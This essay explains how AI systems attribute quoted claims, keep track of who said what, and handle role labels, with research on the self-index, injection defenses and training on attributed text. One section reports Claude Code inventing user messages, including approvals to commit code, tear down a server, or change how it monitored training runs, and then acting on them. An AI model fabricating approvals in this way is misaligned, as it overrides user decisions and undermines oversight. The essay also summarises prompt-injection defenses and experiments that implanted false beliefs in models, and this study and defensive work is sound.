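If few readers check a quotation against its source, the quotation has to be right from the start. A model that types out a quotation can alter it, as ChatGPT did with Trudeau's remark about the trade war. One solution is to have the model output only a pointer to the passage and have an ordinary program copy the words from the source.

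Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes a system of this kind from Invetech, a company that designs medical devices. Applied to Larkfield's page, it would work roughly like this:

1. A program splits the page into passages, stores them and gives each one a unique reference, such as "Larkfield, passage 7" for Hale's remark.
2. The model receives the man's question along with the relevant passages and their references.
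3. The model writes its answer and includes a reference wherever it wants to quote.
4. The program looks up the reference and inserts the stored passage. If the reference doesn't exist, the program treats the quotation as invalid.
5. The interface shows the inserted passage on a blue background, with a link to the source. The model's own prose stays on white.

In the simplest version, the model also writes out the quotation, but the program discards that text and keeps only the reference. None of the text on the blue background comes from the model's output, so the model can't have changed it.

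Yeung reports a preliminary test with 60 cases. No altered quotations appeared in the blue boxes, as the design guarantees. Invented content in the surrounding prose fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven cases to one. This is encouraging, but Invetech ran the test on its own unpublished data, and a difference of about six cases could be due to chance. Yeung also says that users intuitively grasp the difference between blue and white, but gives no measurements.

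Anthropic's *Citations* documents a similar feature for developers who build on Claude. The software splits plain text and PDF files into sentences. Claude writes its citations in a standard internal format, and the software turns each one into the cited text and its location, such as a range of characters or a page number. The answer arrives in blocks. In Anthropic's example, the block "According to the document," has no citation, and the next block, "the grass is green", has the document's sentence "The grass is green." attached.

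The claim in each block is in Claude's words, and only the attached passage is quoted from the document. If the app shows Claude's sentence with a small link, the reader gets a paraphrase and may never see the exact text. Yeung's design puts the source's words in the answer, which takes more space but lets the reader compare them with the commentary without clicking.

Anthropic says the feature can't cite a document or location that the developer didn't supply. In a testimonial in Anthropic's launch announcement, the financial software company Endex said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. That figure combines two different problems, so it doesn't show how many false citations the feature prevented. Claude can't cite a scanned PDF that has no extractable text, and a prompt that demands only structured data may produce few citations or none. An app should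 therefore check for missing citations instead of assuming that every claim has one.

How the program splits a document affects whether a quote includes the speaker's name. If it splits an interview into sentences, it can quote Alexandr Vondra's praise of NATO exactly but leave out his name. Putting his name in the document's title doesn't solve this, because Claude can read the title but can't cite from it. Anthropic lets developers define their own passages and recommends this for transcripts. A developer could store each of Vondra's answers with his name at the start, and have the interface display the name as a label so that it doesn't look like part of the quote.

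Passages shouldn't be too short, either, because they can leave out a qualification in the next sentence, such as "This applies only to healthy adults." Yeung prefers paragraphs, since whole pages would be too much for readers.

Exact quotations can still mislead. Willison (2024), a software developer who recommended Yeung's technique on his blog, noted that the model may pick misleading quotations or add invented details around them. For the tea question, the program could copy "I threw my tablets away after ten days" exactly. It could also copy Hale's sentence correctly below the assistant's invented claim that a nutritionist has approved stopping the tablets. The blue box might make this worse, because a reader who has learned to trust the blue text may also trust the white text above it.

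The program also copies from a stored version of the page, so the interface should show the date the program saved it. If Larkfield has since removed its claim, the quotation is still accurate for that date.

### The headline the BBC never wrote

The layout of a summary can make an AI's words look like the source's own. By late 2024, Apple Intelligence had begun to condense groups of iPhone notifications into short summaries. That December, one appeared under the name BBC News and began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had never reported that he had. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the rest of the notification accurately summarised stories about Syria and South Korea, which probably made the false part more believable.

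A summary of New York Times alerts in November had also included "Netanyahu arrested", when the newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest. Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*, lists several more cases, including one that made it appear that the BBC had announced that the darts player Luke Littler had won a final he hadn't yet played.

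The BBC's name and logo above these summaries attributed them to the BBC, so they didn't need the words "the BBC reports". In Goffman's terms, Apple's software was the author, but the layout made the BBC the principal. Someone checking only the wording could have found that the claim about Mangione was false, but not that readers would blame the BBC for it.

The BBC complained in December, and Apple responded in January by promising to make the role of AI clearer. Publishers and press groups thought this didn't go far enough. Later that month Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, as BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. It kept the summaries for other apps but put them in italics. Apple's release notes, in MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025), describe the italics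 as an addition to the existing symbol for summaries.

The December summaries already carried that symbol, but they still looked like the BBC's work. Italics are only a little better. As heise online's *iOS 18.3* objected, users can't tell from italics alone that a summary may contain errors. They might not even tell that a machine wrote it, since publishers use italics for emphasis, titles and foreign words.

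News summaries returned in 2025 with iOS 26, and this time Apple labeled them in words. 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* describes a permanent label on each one, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". The setting that turns them on has a warning in red, which AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information".

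The label is better than the warning because it names the author when the user reads the summary. The user sees the warning when she chooses the setting, perhaps months before she reads a false headline. But during testing, Apple added the label only to news summaries. If a summary of her sister's messages reverses what her sister meant, she sees only the italics and the symbol, although she is probably more likely to act on that summary than on a headline about Mangione.

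There is little evidence on whether the changes worked. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, the writer recalls about one inaccurate summary a week before the changes and none since. That is one person's memory, and Apple seems to have improved the models as well. A label couldn't have reduced the number of errors. It can change whom people blame for them, but the writer had no way to observe that.

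### Spoken answers

Pearl describes a Wall Street Journal report that Apple is negotiating with publishers to supply news through its voice assistant, Siri. A spoken answer can't use italics, a label or a link, and listeners can't hear quotation marks or look back to see where an attribution began.

There is little research on how to attribute claims aloud. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) compared spoken answers with answers shown on a screen. Some participants suggested that the assistant name a source or give more sources, and others suggested that its voice reflect how confident it was. Comments about length were more common for the spoken answers. This suggests a trade-off, because naming sources aloud makes an answer longer.

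These were only suggestions, and they don't show that listeners would remember a source they had heard or that a change in voice would help them tell speakers apart. A second voice for quotations seems sensible, but if the assistant reads Hale's sentence in a different woman's voice, the man may think he is hearing a recording of Hale. A change in pitch or a long pause might be safer, though he could take either as emphasis or as a sign that the assistant doubts her.

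Until someone tests these options, plain wording is the cautious choice. The assistant should name the source before the claim, so that the man doesn't take the claim as the assistant's own. Spoken answers should mostly paraphrase, since a long quotation needs an audible ending such as "end of quote". The tea answer might be, "No, keep taking your tablets. Larkfield, which sells the tea, says it lowers blood pressure, but I found no measurements on its page." If the man has a phone nearby, the assistant can send the links to it.

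A developer who wants to try a second voice for quoted material should test it by asking listeners ten minutes later who said what. Listeners may like the voice and still not remember which words were quoted.

### When the user quotes something back

Attribution can also fail when a user quotes the assistant's words back to it. Suppose the woman with the hay fever tablets selects "Drowsiness is most common in the first three days" in an earlier answer, presses a Quote button and types "Who says so?" The meaning is obvious on her screen, where the quotation sits above her question, but the model may receive only the question.

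assistant-ui's *Quote Selected Text*, a guide to a set of components for building chat interfaces, explains how this happens. The interface stores the selected text in the message's metadata, which is information attached to a message but separate from its content. Unless the developer's server extracts the quotation and adds it to what the model reads, the model never sees it. It might then guess which claim she means and name the source of a different one. From her side, it would look as though the assistant had read the quotation and got it wrong.

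assistant-ui supplies a function that solves this by placing the quotation at the start of the user's message as a block quotation. The model now has the words, but they arrive under the user's role label and nothing states who wrote them. The assistant could easily reply "As you said, drowsiness is most common in the first three days", which would credit her with a claim that it had relayed from the leaflet. assistant-ui's example for OpenAI models has the same weakness, because it introduces the text with "Referring to:" and no name.

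The interface stores the identifier of the message that the quoted text came from. A developer can use it to find the original and tell the model, "The user is quoting your earlier answer, which cited the leaflet." It also helps to pass on the whole sentence, because a user who selects only the second half of "According to the leaflet, drowsiness is most common in the first three days" leaves out the attribution.

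assistant-ui also suggests a different method for Claude, which is to supply the quoted text as a source that Claude can cite. This gives the model the exact words, but it could let the assistant support a claim by citing its own earlier answer. If the first answer was wrong, the second would repeat the mistake with a citation attached. The developer should label such text as the assistant's own and point back to the leaflet, which is the only evidence in the conversation.

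When the assistant quotes a file, the server should likewise send the file's name, the location of the passage and, if there are several speakers, the name of the person quoted. The file may no longer be available when the user asks about it. When a user removes a set of files from the active selection in Adobe's assistant, the old answers and their citations stay in the chat, but the assistant no longer uses those files for new answers. If the woman removes the leaflet and then asks whether her quotation from it is complete, the assistant should tell her that it can no longer open the leaflet.

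## How a model tells its own words from other people's

A harness can mark the sentence about drowsiness as part of the model's own earlier answer, but that helps only if the model uses the information. The model reads its last reply, the woman's question and the leaflet as one continuous text. It has two kinds of clue about who wrote each part, the role label in front of it and its style. In most conversations both clues point to the same speaker, so researchers have to separate them to find out which one a model relies on.

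### The same text under three labels

Li and colleagues changed only the label on each text. They used 150 short, neutral descriptions that contained no "I", "you" or instructions. Each description appeared once as an assistant message, once as a user message and once as a system message, each time followed by a further user message. Any difference in how a model treated the three versions therefore came from the label, or from formatting that some chat templates add to assistant messages.

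Models from different developers got the same descriptions, so a model's "own" message in this experiment is one that the conversation assigns to it, regardless of who wrote it. This is a fair test of a deployed assistant, which can use only the conversation to work out what it wrote earlier.

Inside a model, each token has a long list of numbers, called its representation, which the model's layers update one after another. Li and colleagues describe it with a formula that comes down to this:

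*h* ≈ *c* + *m* · *u* + *ε*

Here *h* is the representation at one layer and one position in the text, and *c* is the part that depends on the content and on what the model is computing. The switch *m* is 1 in assistant messages and 0 in user or system messages, so the offset *u* is present only in the model's own messages. The term *ε* covers everything else. Li and colleagues call *u* the *self-index*, a difference in the representation that marks text as belonging to the model's own role.

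If a model has a self-index, the user and system versions of a description should lie close together, with the assistant version farther from both. The test divides the distance between the user and system versions by the average distance from the assistant version to each of them. If the user and system versions are 2 units apart and the assistant version is 10 units from each, the ratio is 0.2. A layer carries the self-index if, in at least 80% of the 75 descriptions the researchers set aside for testing, this ratio is smaller than the same ratio calculated with either the user or the system version as the separate one. To pass, a model needs at least one such layer after the first third of its depth.

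Thirteen of the 25 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, met this standard. In Qwen3.8-27B, all 64 layers did. In that model, the difference between the assistant version and the others was as large in the last third of a message as in the first, whereas the difference between the user and system versions fell by half. The descriptions were only about 50 to 65 tokens long, so it's hard to know how well a model distinguishes the user from the system over a long pasted document.

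A model can have the self-index without being able to use it to answer a question. Li and colleagues asked each model whether the assistant, the user or the system had written an earlier message. When the message was its own, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you", meaning the assistant, a probability of 0.77. For user and system messages, that probability never rose above 0.07. Of the 25 models, thirteen had the self-index, and seven of those recognised their own messages. The other twelve had no self-index and did not recognise theirs. If the two abilities were unrelated, all seven models that recognised their own messages would fall among the thirteen by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

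The standard for recognition is low, however. A model passes if it answers "you" for its own messages at least 10 percentage points more often than for other people's. On the descriptions set aside for testing, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 99% of its own messages. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B also passed, although it answered "you" for only 24% of its own messages and 5% of the user's. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that passes will recognise most of its own messages.

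The classification also depends on where the message appears in the conversation. In the main test, the message came at the very start, where an assistant does not usually speak. Gemma-4-31B showed no self-index in that test, but when the message followed a user's request, the model both carried the mark and recognised its own messages.

Neither ability was related to a model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and both were only weakly related to its total size, so a developer can't guess them from a model's reputation. Qwen3.8-27B has a self-index, but Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which have the same architecture, do not, so the difference probably comes from training.

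### Editing the mark

A model might carry the mark but recognise its own messages in some other way. To check, Li and colleagues edited the mark in six models, one of which they ran both with and without written reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. Then, as the model read its own message, they replaced the representation's values along those directions with the values from the user version and left the rest of the representation unchanged.

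After this edit, the models claimed at most 7% of their own messages. The reverse edit, which gave a user's message the assistant's values, made every model claim more of the user's messages. It closed only 9% of the gap between the two kinds of message in GLM-5.3-Flash, but more than the whole gap in two other models. Edits along eight random directions had much less effect. The edited models could still multiply two-digit numbers and report the last number in the message at least 93% of the time, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

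Few people ever ask an assistant directly who wrote a message, so Li and colleagues also used a number-guessing game in which authorship matters but nobody asks about it. One player, the setter, thinks of a secret number, and the other guesses it. A message announces that its writer is the setter. The model should reply "Go ahead" if that message has the assistant label, and guess a number if it has the user label.

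Five of the seven set-ups played the game well enough for the edits to be informative. The researchers tried both edits under one or two versions of the rules, for 18 combinations in total. The model shifted towards the role predicted for that edit in 13 combinations and didn't change in the other five. The effect was sometimes total, as when the first edit made gpt-oss-120b stop acting as the setter in every game. But Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning never changed its move after that edit, although the same edit had made it disown its messages when asked. It presumably had another way to work out its role in the game.

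The two set-ups that dropped out, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE, both count as recognising their own messages, yet in at least seven of eight trial games they acted as the setter when the user had said that he was the setter. So a model can answer questions about authorship correctly more often than chance and still not act on the answers. An assistant that correctly says, when asked, that the landlord wrote "I will keep your deposit" may still lose track of that while it drafts the tenant's reply.

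The self-index can also depend on small formatting details. Qwen3.8-27B's template puts an empty reasoning block before the model's earlier replies. When Li and colleagues used the template's own setting to remove that block, the probability of "you" in the tests without reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning, the model still identified 63% of its messages as its own. The block can't be the whole explanation, because two other models have a self-index without any such formatting, and the mark worked when the researchers copied it into user messages that had no block. But a developer who turns the block off to save a few tokens could leave the assistant unable to recognise its own replies.

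### What the self-index leaves out

Researchers need a model's internal representations to measure its self-index, and the makers of Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini don't publish them. The study therefore doesn't show whether those models have a self-index. Outsiders could still test these models with the authorship question and the game, which require only the model's answers.

Li and colleagues also deliberately set aside the question of subjective experience. They use "functional self" to mean only that a model can distinguish what belongs to its own role from what comes from outside. A program could do this without having any subjective experience.

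A more practical limit for an assistant that relays other people's claims is that the self-index only separates the model's own words from everyone else's. The user and system versions of a text lie close together by definition. The experiment didn't test whether a model can distinguish the tenant's words from those of the landlord whose email she pasted into her message, and it included no messages from tools. The self-index also depends on correct labels, so if a harness puts the user's words under the assistant label, even a model with a perfect self-index will treat them as its own.

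### Recognising a style

A model might also recognise its own writing by how it sounds. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested this with a small chat model from Meta in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*. The model first summarised articles or continued passages that people had also summarised or continued. It then received one text at a time, with the original instructions but no label that revealed the author, and had to answer whether it had written that text.

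An answer counted as correct if the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human-written text, so guessing would score 50%.

| Texts | Chat model | Base model, before chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of news articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers and summaries based on Wikipedia | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of passages from Reddit, legislation and elsewhere | 65.8% | 48.5% |

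The chat model did slightly better than chance on three of the four sets, and the base model did not beat chance on any. Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model became familiar with its own output during the training that turned it into an assistant.

The model may have learned to recognize chatbot writing in general rather than its own style. In another version of the test, it had to pick its own text out of a pair. At first it often could, whether the other text came from a person or another AI model, but it was using length as a clue because its own texts tended to be longer. Once the researchers had trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could still tell its own work from a person's but largely lost the ability to tell it from another chatbot's. Recognizing chatbot writing in general would explain most of that result as well as recognizing its own style would.

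Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction inside the model related to authorship. By adding it to the model's representations or subtracting it, they could make the model claim or deny having written almost any text. This resembles the editing experiment by Li and colleagues, but recognizing text that sounds like your own is a different ability from knowing which messages the conversation assigns to you. It requires no conversation, and a model could keep track of its assigned messages perfectly even if they were in somebody else's style.

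The label and the style of a text can indicate different authors in ordinary use. Suppose the tenant pastes into a new conversation the letter that the assistant drafted for her last week, with two sentences of her own added. The label attributes the whole letter to her, but the style suggests that the assistant wrote most of it. If the assistant goes by style and writes "as I explained in my letter", it claims as its own her two sentences and a letter she has already signed. The label is the better guide here because she adopted the letter as her own statement.

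*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found, however, that models often infer the speaker from a text's style instead of its role label. The researchers trained probes to read from a model's internal states which role it assigned to a piece of text. One of the models they examined, gpt-oss-20b, is also among the seven that recognised their own messages in the Sydney study. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues chose descriptions with no distinctive style, which left the label as the main clue. A model that uses labels in those conditions may not use them when a text sounds strongly like someone else.

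### Messages the user never sent

Gareth Dwyer noticed another mistake by Claude Code that January, besides the one with the typos. He had asked it to find cheap flights, and it asked him whether to search again for the missing routes. According to Dwyer, it then answered its own question as if it were him. It thanked itself, praised a fare of $875 between Amsterdam and Johannesburg, and said he would check the other routes manually. This did no harm, but Claude Code had invented a plan for him as well as a message.

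In his April article, Dwyer collected similar reports from other people. Claude asked one of them, "Shall I commit this progress?" and took its own question as the user's approval. In another case it wrote "Tear down the H100 too", about a server with an expensive AI chip, and later insisted that the user had said it. Many readers replied that people shouldn't give an assistant so much access. Dwyer considers that a separate issue, because people can decide how far to trust an assistant's judgement only if it doesn't invent their decisions.

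Two users describe a more regular pattern in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* (2026). They had left Claude Code alone to check periodically on other models' training. Between checks, it sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:", occasionally with an instruction to change how it monitored the runs, and then obeyed. They saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A commenter on their post reported that Claude had fabricated the message "Yes, please commit" just after a notice that a background task had finished. When he objected, Claude agreed that the message wasn't his, the opposite of what it had told Dwyer, and said that it hadn't changed anything.

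An assistant can also credit the user with material it found itself. A user of one search company's assistant complained that Claude 3.7 kept treating its own web search results as something he was showing it, as though he were uploading the same files again with every message, long after the conversation had moved on. If that assistant then wrote "the article you shared", a reader of the transcript would think the user had vouched for a page he might never have opened.

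Like Dwyer's cases, these are individual reports, and people are far more likely to notice an invented message when it leads to something bad. The reports can't show whether Claude makes the error more often than other models do.

### Is it the harness or the model?

Two different faults could produce the same screenshot. The harness might label the assistant's text as the user's, so the model correctly reads a record that is wrong. Or the record might be right, but the model might write something that sounds like a user and then mistake it for a user's message.

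The second fault can occur even though a model normally can't open a real user turn by itself. In most systems, the special token that opens a user's turn also makes the software stop generating, but the model can still type the ordinary characters "Human:" in the middle of its own turn and carry on. The resulting text has the assistant label and the user's style. If the model relies on style when it reads the text back, it will attribute it to the user, which fits what Ye and colleagues found. This would also explain why Claude sounded so sure when it told Dwyer that the message was his.

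There is evidence for both faults. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code list a fix for a bug affecting messages that a user typed while watching a subagent, a helper that the main assistant had started. The software hid these messages from the subagent's transcript and "misattributed" them "to the parent AI". This was plainly a harness error, but the reverse of Dwyer's case, because the software attributed the user's words to the assistant.

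A bug report about the coding program Cursor, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), shows both faults in one conversation. The agent, which was running on Claude Opus 4.7, had offered its user a choice between options A, B and C. A message then appeared, with a date and time, in which the user chose B. He hadn't sent it, but the agent proceeded as if he had. A member of Cursor's staff confirmed two causes. Cursor's software had been inserting the sentence "Your previous response was interrupted" after complete replies, and the model had been repeating the tags that Cursor places around users' messages. Together they created a loop that used up part of the user's paid allowance. Cursor later said it had greatly reduced the first problem and was still tracking the second.

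Dwyer hoped that Anthropic would publish an explanation of his cases. The nearest thing to one seems to be a line in the notes for a Claude Code update from the summer of 2026, where Anthropic wrote that notices about background tasks "now explicitly state that no human input has occurred", to prevent Claude from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". So Anthropic concedes that such approvals appeared and that Claude acted on some of them, but doesn't say who fabricated them. The line closely matches the comment about the background task. The fix suggests that Anthropic saw the problem as at least partly the model's, because giving the model an extra sentence to read wouldn't repair a harness that applied the wrong labels.

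Anthropic did publish a detailed account of some other faults in Claude Code that spring. One of them kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so the model carried on "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Users reported forgetfulness and odd choices, which they could easily have blamed on the model. Anthropic had full access to the system and still took some time to trace the fault to its software, so an outsider with a screenshot should be slow to decide whether the model or the software is at fault.

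A developer can find out who wrote the invented message by saving the exact text that the harness sends to the model. If the message appears there under the user label, the harness or something else put it there. If it appears inside an assistant message, the model wrote it. Either way, the program should not rely on the model's reading of the conversation for permission to do something serious. It can record that the user pressed a button or sent a message, and refuse to publish an article or delete a server without such a record. With this check, Claude Code could not have published Dwyer's typos by writing "Please deploy" itself.

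### Putting text under the right label

The simplest remedy is to put only what the user wrote under the user label. Many programs also put reminders and notices for the model there because it is convenient.

The programmer Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages* (2026), describes adapting vLLM, a program for running open models, to work with Claude Code. Claude Code had begun to send system messages in the middle of conversations, which vLLM rejected. When he relabelled them as user messages and wrapped them in explanatory tags, the models discussed the contents "as if I'm the one saying it". He reports that no amount of tagging helped much, so he moved the messages to the top of the conversation, where models expect system instructions. This is one person's experience, reported without counts, but it is a reason to be wary of using tags to correct a wrong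 role label.

Leaving the messages where they were didn't work well for him either. Some templates rejected them, and changing the template only removed the error. Another contributor to the discussion pointed out that a template can accept a label even if the model was never trained to understand it.

Anthropic's recent models support system messages in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* reserves them for facts and instructions from the operator or the harness, for example that a file has changed or that the assistant is running out of tokens. Web pages, documents and tool output must not go into a system message, because Claude would treat them as coming from the operator. They belong in blocks that the developer marks as tool results.

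A user may type something while the assistant is still working. For most of its models, Anthropic recommends passing this on in a system message that says the user sent it, so the user's words are attributed inside another speaker's turn. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 may ignore a system message that follows a tool result, because Anthropic trained them to be suspicious of instructions that arrive that way. For these two models, the user's words should go in a separate text block after the tool result, and the harness should never put its own notices in that block. Anthropic gives this advice without published measurements, but it does show that an arrangement of messages that suits one model can be wrong for a closely related one, so a developer who changes models needs to check the labels again.

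### Labels on every passage

A role label covers a whole message, but one message may contain ten pages of search results by ten authors. The harness can label each passage with its source, its speaker and how it entered the conversation. For Larkfield's page, the label on one passage might read "Found by the assistant's search. Website of Larkfield, which sells the tea. Speaker: Ruth Hale, employee." The search note matters as much as the names, because it lets the model know that the user didn't supply the page.

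In Anthropic's interface, tool results are sent in messages with the user role, and only the block type distinguishes them from what the user typed. A harness that merged the blocks into plain text would erase that distinction. This may be why some assistants thank their users for search results, though nobody has published the cause of the complaint about Claude 3.7.

*Delimiters* are markers that show where a passage begins and ends. They are easy to add, but a model or a document can reproduce them. Escaping a tag means converting any copy of it inside a message into harmless text. The software in the Cursor case had not done this, so the model's copies looked like real user messages. A developer should escape tags in everything the model reads, including the model's own earlier output. The closing marker deserves as much care as the opening one. Li and colleagues edited Qwen3.8-27B and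 the gpt-oss models at different places in the text and found that the models read the self-index mainly at the tokens that end a message.

Markers at the start and end of a long passage may also be too far from its middle to have much effect there. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines and colleagues at Microsoft put a special character between all the words of an outside document, so that every part of it carried a sign of its origin. This worked much better than start and end markers alone. With their best methods, the share of planted instructions that models obeyed fell from over half to under 2%. However, the experiment used older models and measured only obedience, and an assistant could ignore every instruction on Larkfield's page and still repeat the company's slogan as its own opinion.

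### Marking the source inside the network

Delimiters and labels are also text, so the model still has to infer which words they apply to. Some researchers have instead changed the network so that every token carries a mark of its source from the start.

Normally a word enters the model as the same list of numbers, its *embedding*, whoever wrote it. "Drive" in the manufacturer's leaflet and "drive" in the woman's question start out identical, apart from their positions in the text, and the layers have to work out from the surrounding labels who wrote each one. In *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), Wu and colleagues add a second list of numbers to each token, learned during training, which depends on whether the token belongs to the system instructions, the user's prompt or outside data. These lists resemble the offset *u* in the formula above, except that the designers build them in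 rather than relying on the model to develop one. Average scores rose by up to 15.75% and 18.68% on two benchmarks that test how well models follow the right instructions when others conflict with them.

In *ASIDE*, Zverev and colleagues (2025) rotate the embeddings of all data tokens and leave those of instructions alone. Rotation changes the direction of an embedding, the vector of numbers that represents a token, but keeps its length and its relation to the other data tokens. This adds no parameters, but the model needs training to make sense of the rotated tokens. The models they trained this way separated instructions from data much better and were about as useful as before.

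Software outside the network has to supply these marks, so a user or a web page can't forge them by imitating a style. A harness that marks a passage incorrectly can still mislead the model. Developers who use a model through a company's interface can't add the marks because they have no access to the model's embeddings.

Both designs are also too narrow for relaying claims, because they only separate text that may give orders from text that may not. *ASIDE* would apply the same rotation to the leaflet, a Reddit joke, Hale's cautious remark and Larkfield's slogan. A model built this way should be less likely to obey the slogan, but it would still depend on the words "Ruth Hale says" to attribute the cautious remark to her.

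## Training a model to keep speakers apart

A model can use the words "Ruth Hale says" only if its training has taught it what they imply. Developers usually train an assistant in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of documents. In *fine-tuning*, it learns from example conversations. *Preference training* then uses pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely, and some developers add automatic rewards, such as for correct citations. The data can lose the speaker's name at any of these stages.

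### Labels on documents

Most pretraining documents have no label showing where they came from, so Larkfield's slogan about its tea and a passage from a pharmacology textbook would differ only in content and style. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues restored each page's domain in a line above its text, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". They removed these lines for the last 10% of training, because models trained only on labelled text performed worse when people used them without labels.

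With this method, a 1.6-billion-parameter model matched a conventionally trained one on standard tests after training on a third less data. The labels also gave users some control over the model's output. For example, putting Wikipedia's address before a prompt made the model write less harmful text.

So the model learned what sort of text each site publishes, but not how to report who had made a particular claim, because its training never required it to name a source. The labels may even do some harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages whose hidden properties the researchers controlled, and found that labels made models worse at inferring those properties from a short text. If the same holds for real language, a model trained with addresses might be slower to recognize that one pasted sentence comes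 from an advertisement.

*Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023) argued that models should cite their training data, but warned that people might trust the citations without checking them. Khalifa and colleagues tried this on a small scale in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They gave each training document an identifier, then fine-tuned a model to answer questions and add the identifier of the document that supported each answer. The model learned to do this with little loss of general language ability, but the documents were synthetic biographies. Search assistants can now attach a page directly to an answer, which is easier to check than a citation the model generates from its training.

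Models can also learn which sources to believe. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on text in which two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots. For some chatbots, the data also included examples of their behaviour, which showed that one outlet was right more often. When asked about chatbots without such examples, the models gave the more reliable outlet's answer. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) suggests that a similar process could help models form true beliefs about the world.

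A respectable name alone seems to have much less effect. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that models learned false facts from invented documents, and that it made no clear difference whether the documents credited famous institutions, made-up ones or none. The TechNews experiment gave the model a track record to learn from, whereas these documents offered only prestige. So a developer who wants a model to treat Larkfield's claims with caution probably needs examples of those claims turning out to be wrong, as well as the company's name at the top of the page.

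### Does "X says P" become P?

If a training document attributes a claim to its source, the model might learn that Larkfield says its tea works without learning that the tea works. The closest experiments suggest that labels of this kind only partly prevent a model from learning the claim as fact.

Slocum and colleagues tested the most explicit label, a statement that the document is false. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 documents about a single false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is about 350°F). Another model wrote the documents, which included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. Normally, the trained model repeated the false temperature and also used it when writing code for a smart oven.

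The researchers then put a disclaimer at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another version identified which parts were untrue, and a third described the document as "a fake document from Makebelievistan". These disclaimers weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on its belief in plausible ones. Yet the model easily recognised that such a document was untrustworthy when the researchers showed it one and asked.

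One possible reason is that a disclaimer takes up one line, while the rest of the document repeats the false claim. The model gets better at predicting those sentences by learning what they have in common, whether or not it could have judged them false if asked. The number of documents also matters. Models usually came to believe plausible claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so one page of Larkfield's advertising is unlikely to have much effect, but a slogan that thousands of shops have copied might.

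Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) compare reported and first-person text more directly in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They fine-tuned models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. All the reactions in a set reflected one belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", but the belief was almost never named. The models then chose between replies on a questionnaire written by clinicians. The figures below show, in percentage points, how much more often they picked the reply that matched the trained belief on kinds of question not in the training data.

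| How the same sentences appeared in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts ("Sam thought: ...") | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Crediting the thoughts to Sam removed only about a fifth to a quarter of the effect. The name had some influence, because training on Sam's thoughts changed the models' judgements about Sam more than their judgements about themselves, but the difference was only 2 to 4 points. Even with the worksheet, more than half of the original effect remained.

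These results don't apply directly to leaflets and advertisements. The four versions differed in format as well as in speaker, and the thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts although it was in the first person. Beliefs about oneself also aren't factual claims that a model can compare with what it already knows. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that "Larkfield says" will keep the model from believing a slogan.

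An attribution has a little more effect when the model reads it in a prompt, but the effect isn't always useful. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, the words "Someone said that" made models more likely to move their estimates away from the claim. The model olmo2 did this in 22% of cases, compared with 16% when the claim had no speaker. Models may have learned from human conversation that people say "someone said" when they doubt a claim, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

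If a claim is disputed or might change, it is better for a developer to let the assistant retrieve it with its source when somebody asks than to train the model on thousands of copies. If the claim is already in the training data, adding documents that examine it should help more than adding another line at the top of each copy. Slocum and colleagues found that models adopted beliefs most readily when the documents agreed with one another, but they didn't test how many critical documents it would take to reverse a belief.

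### What the loss mask covers

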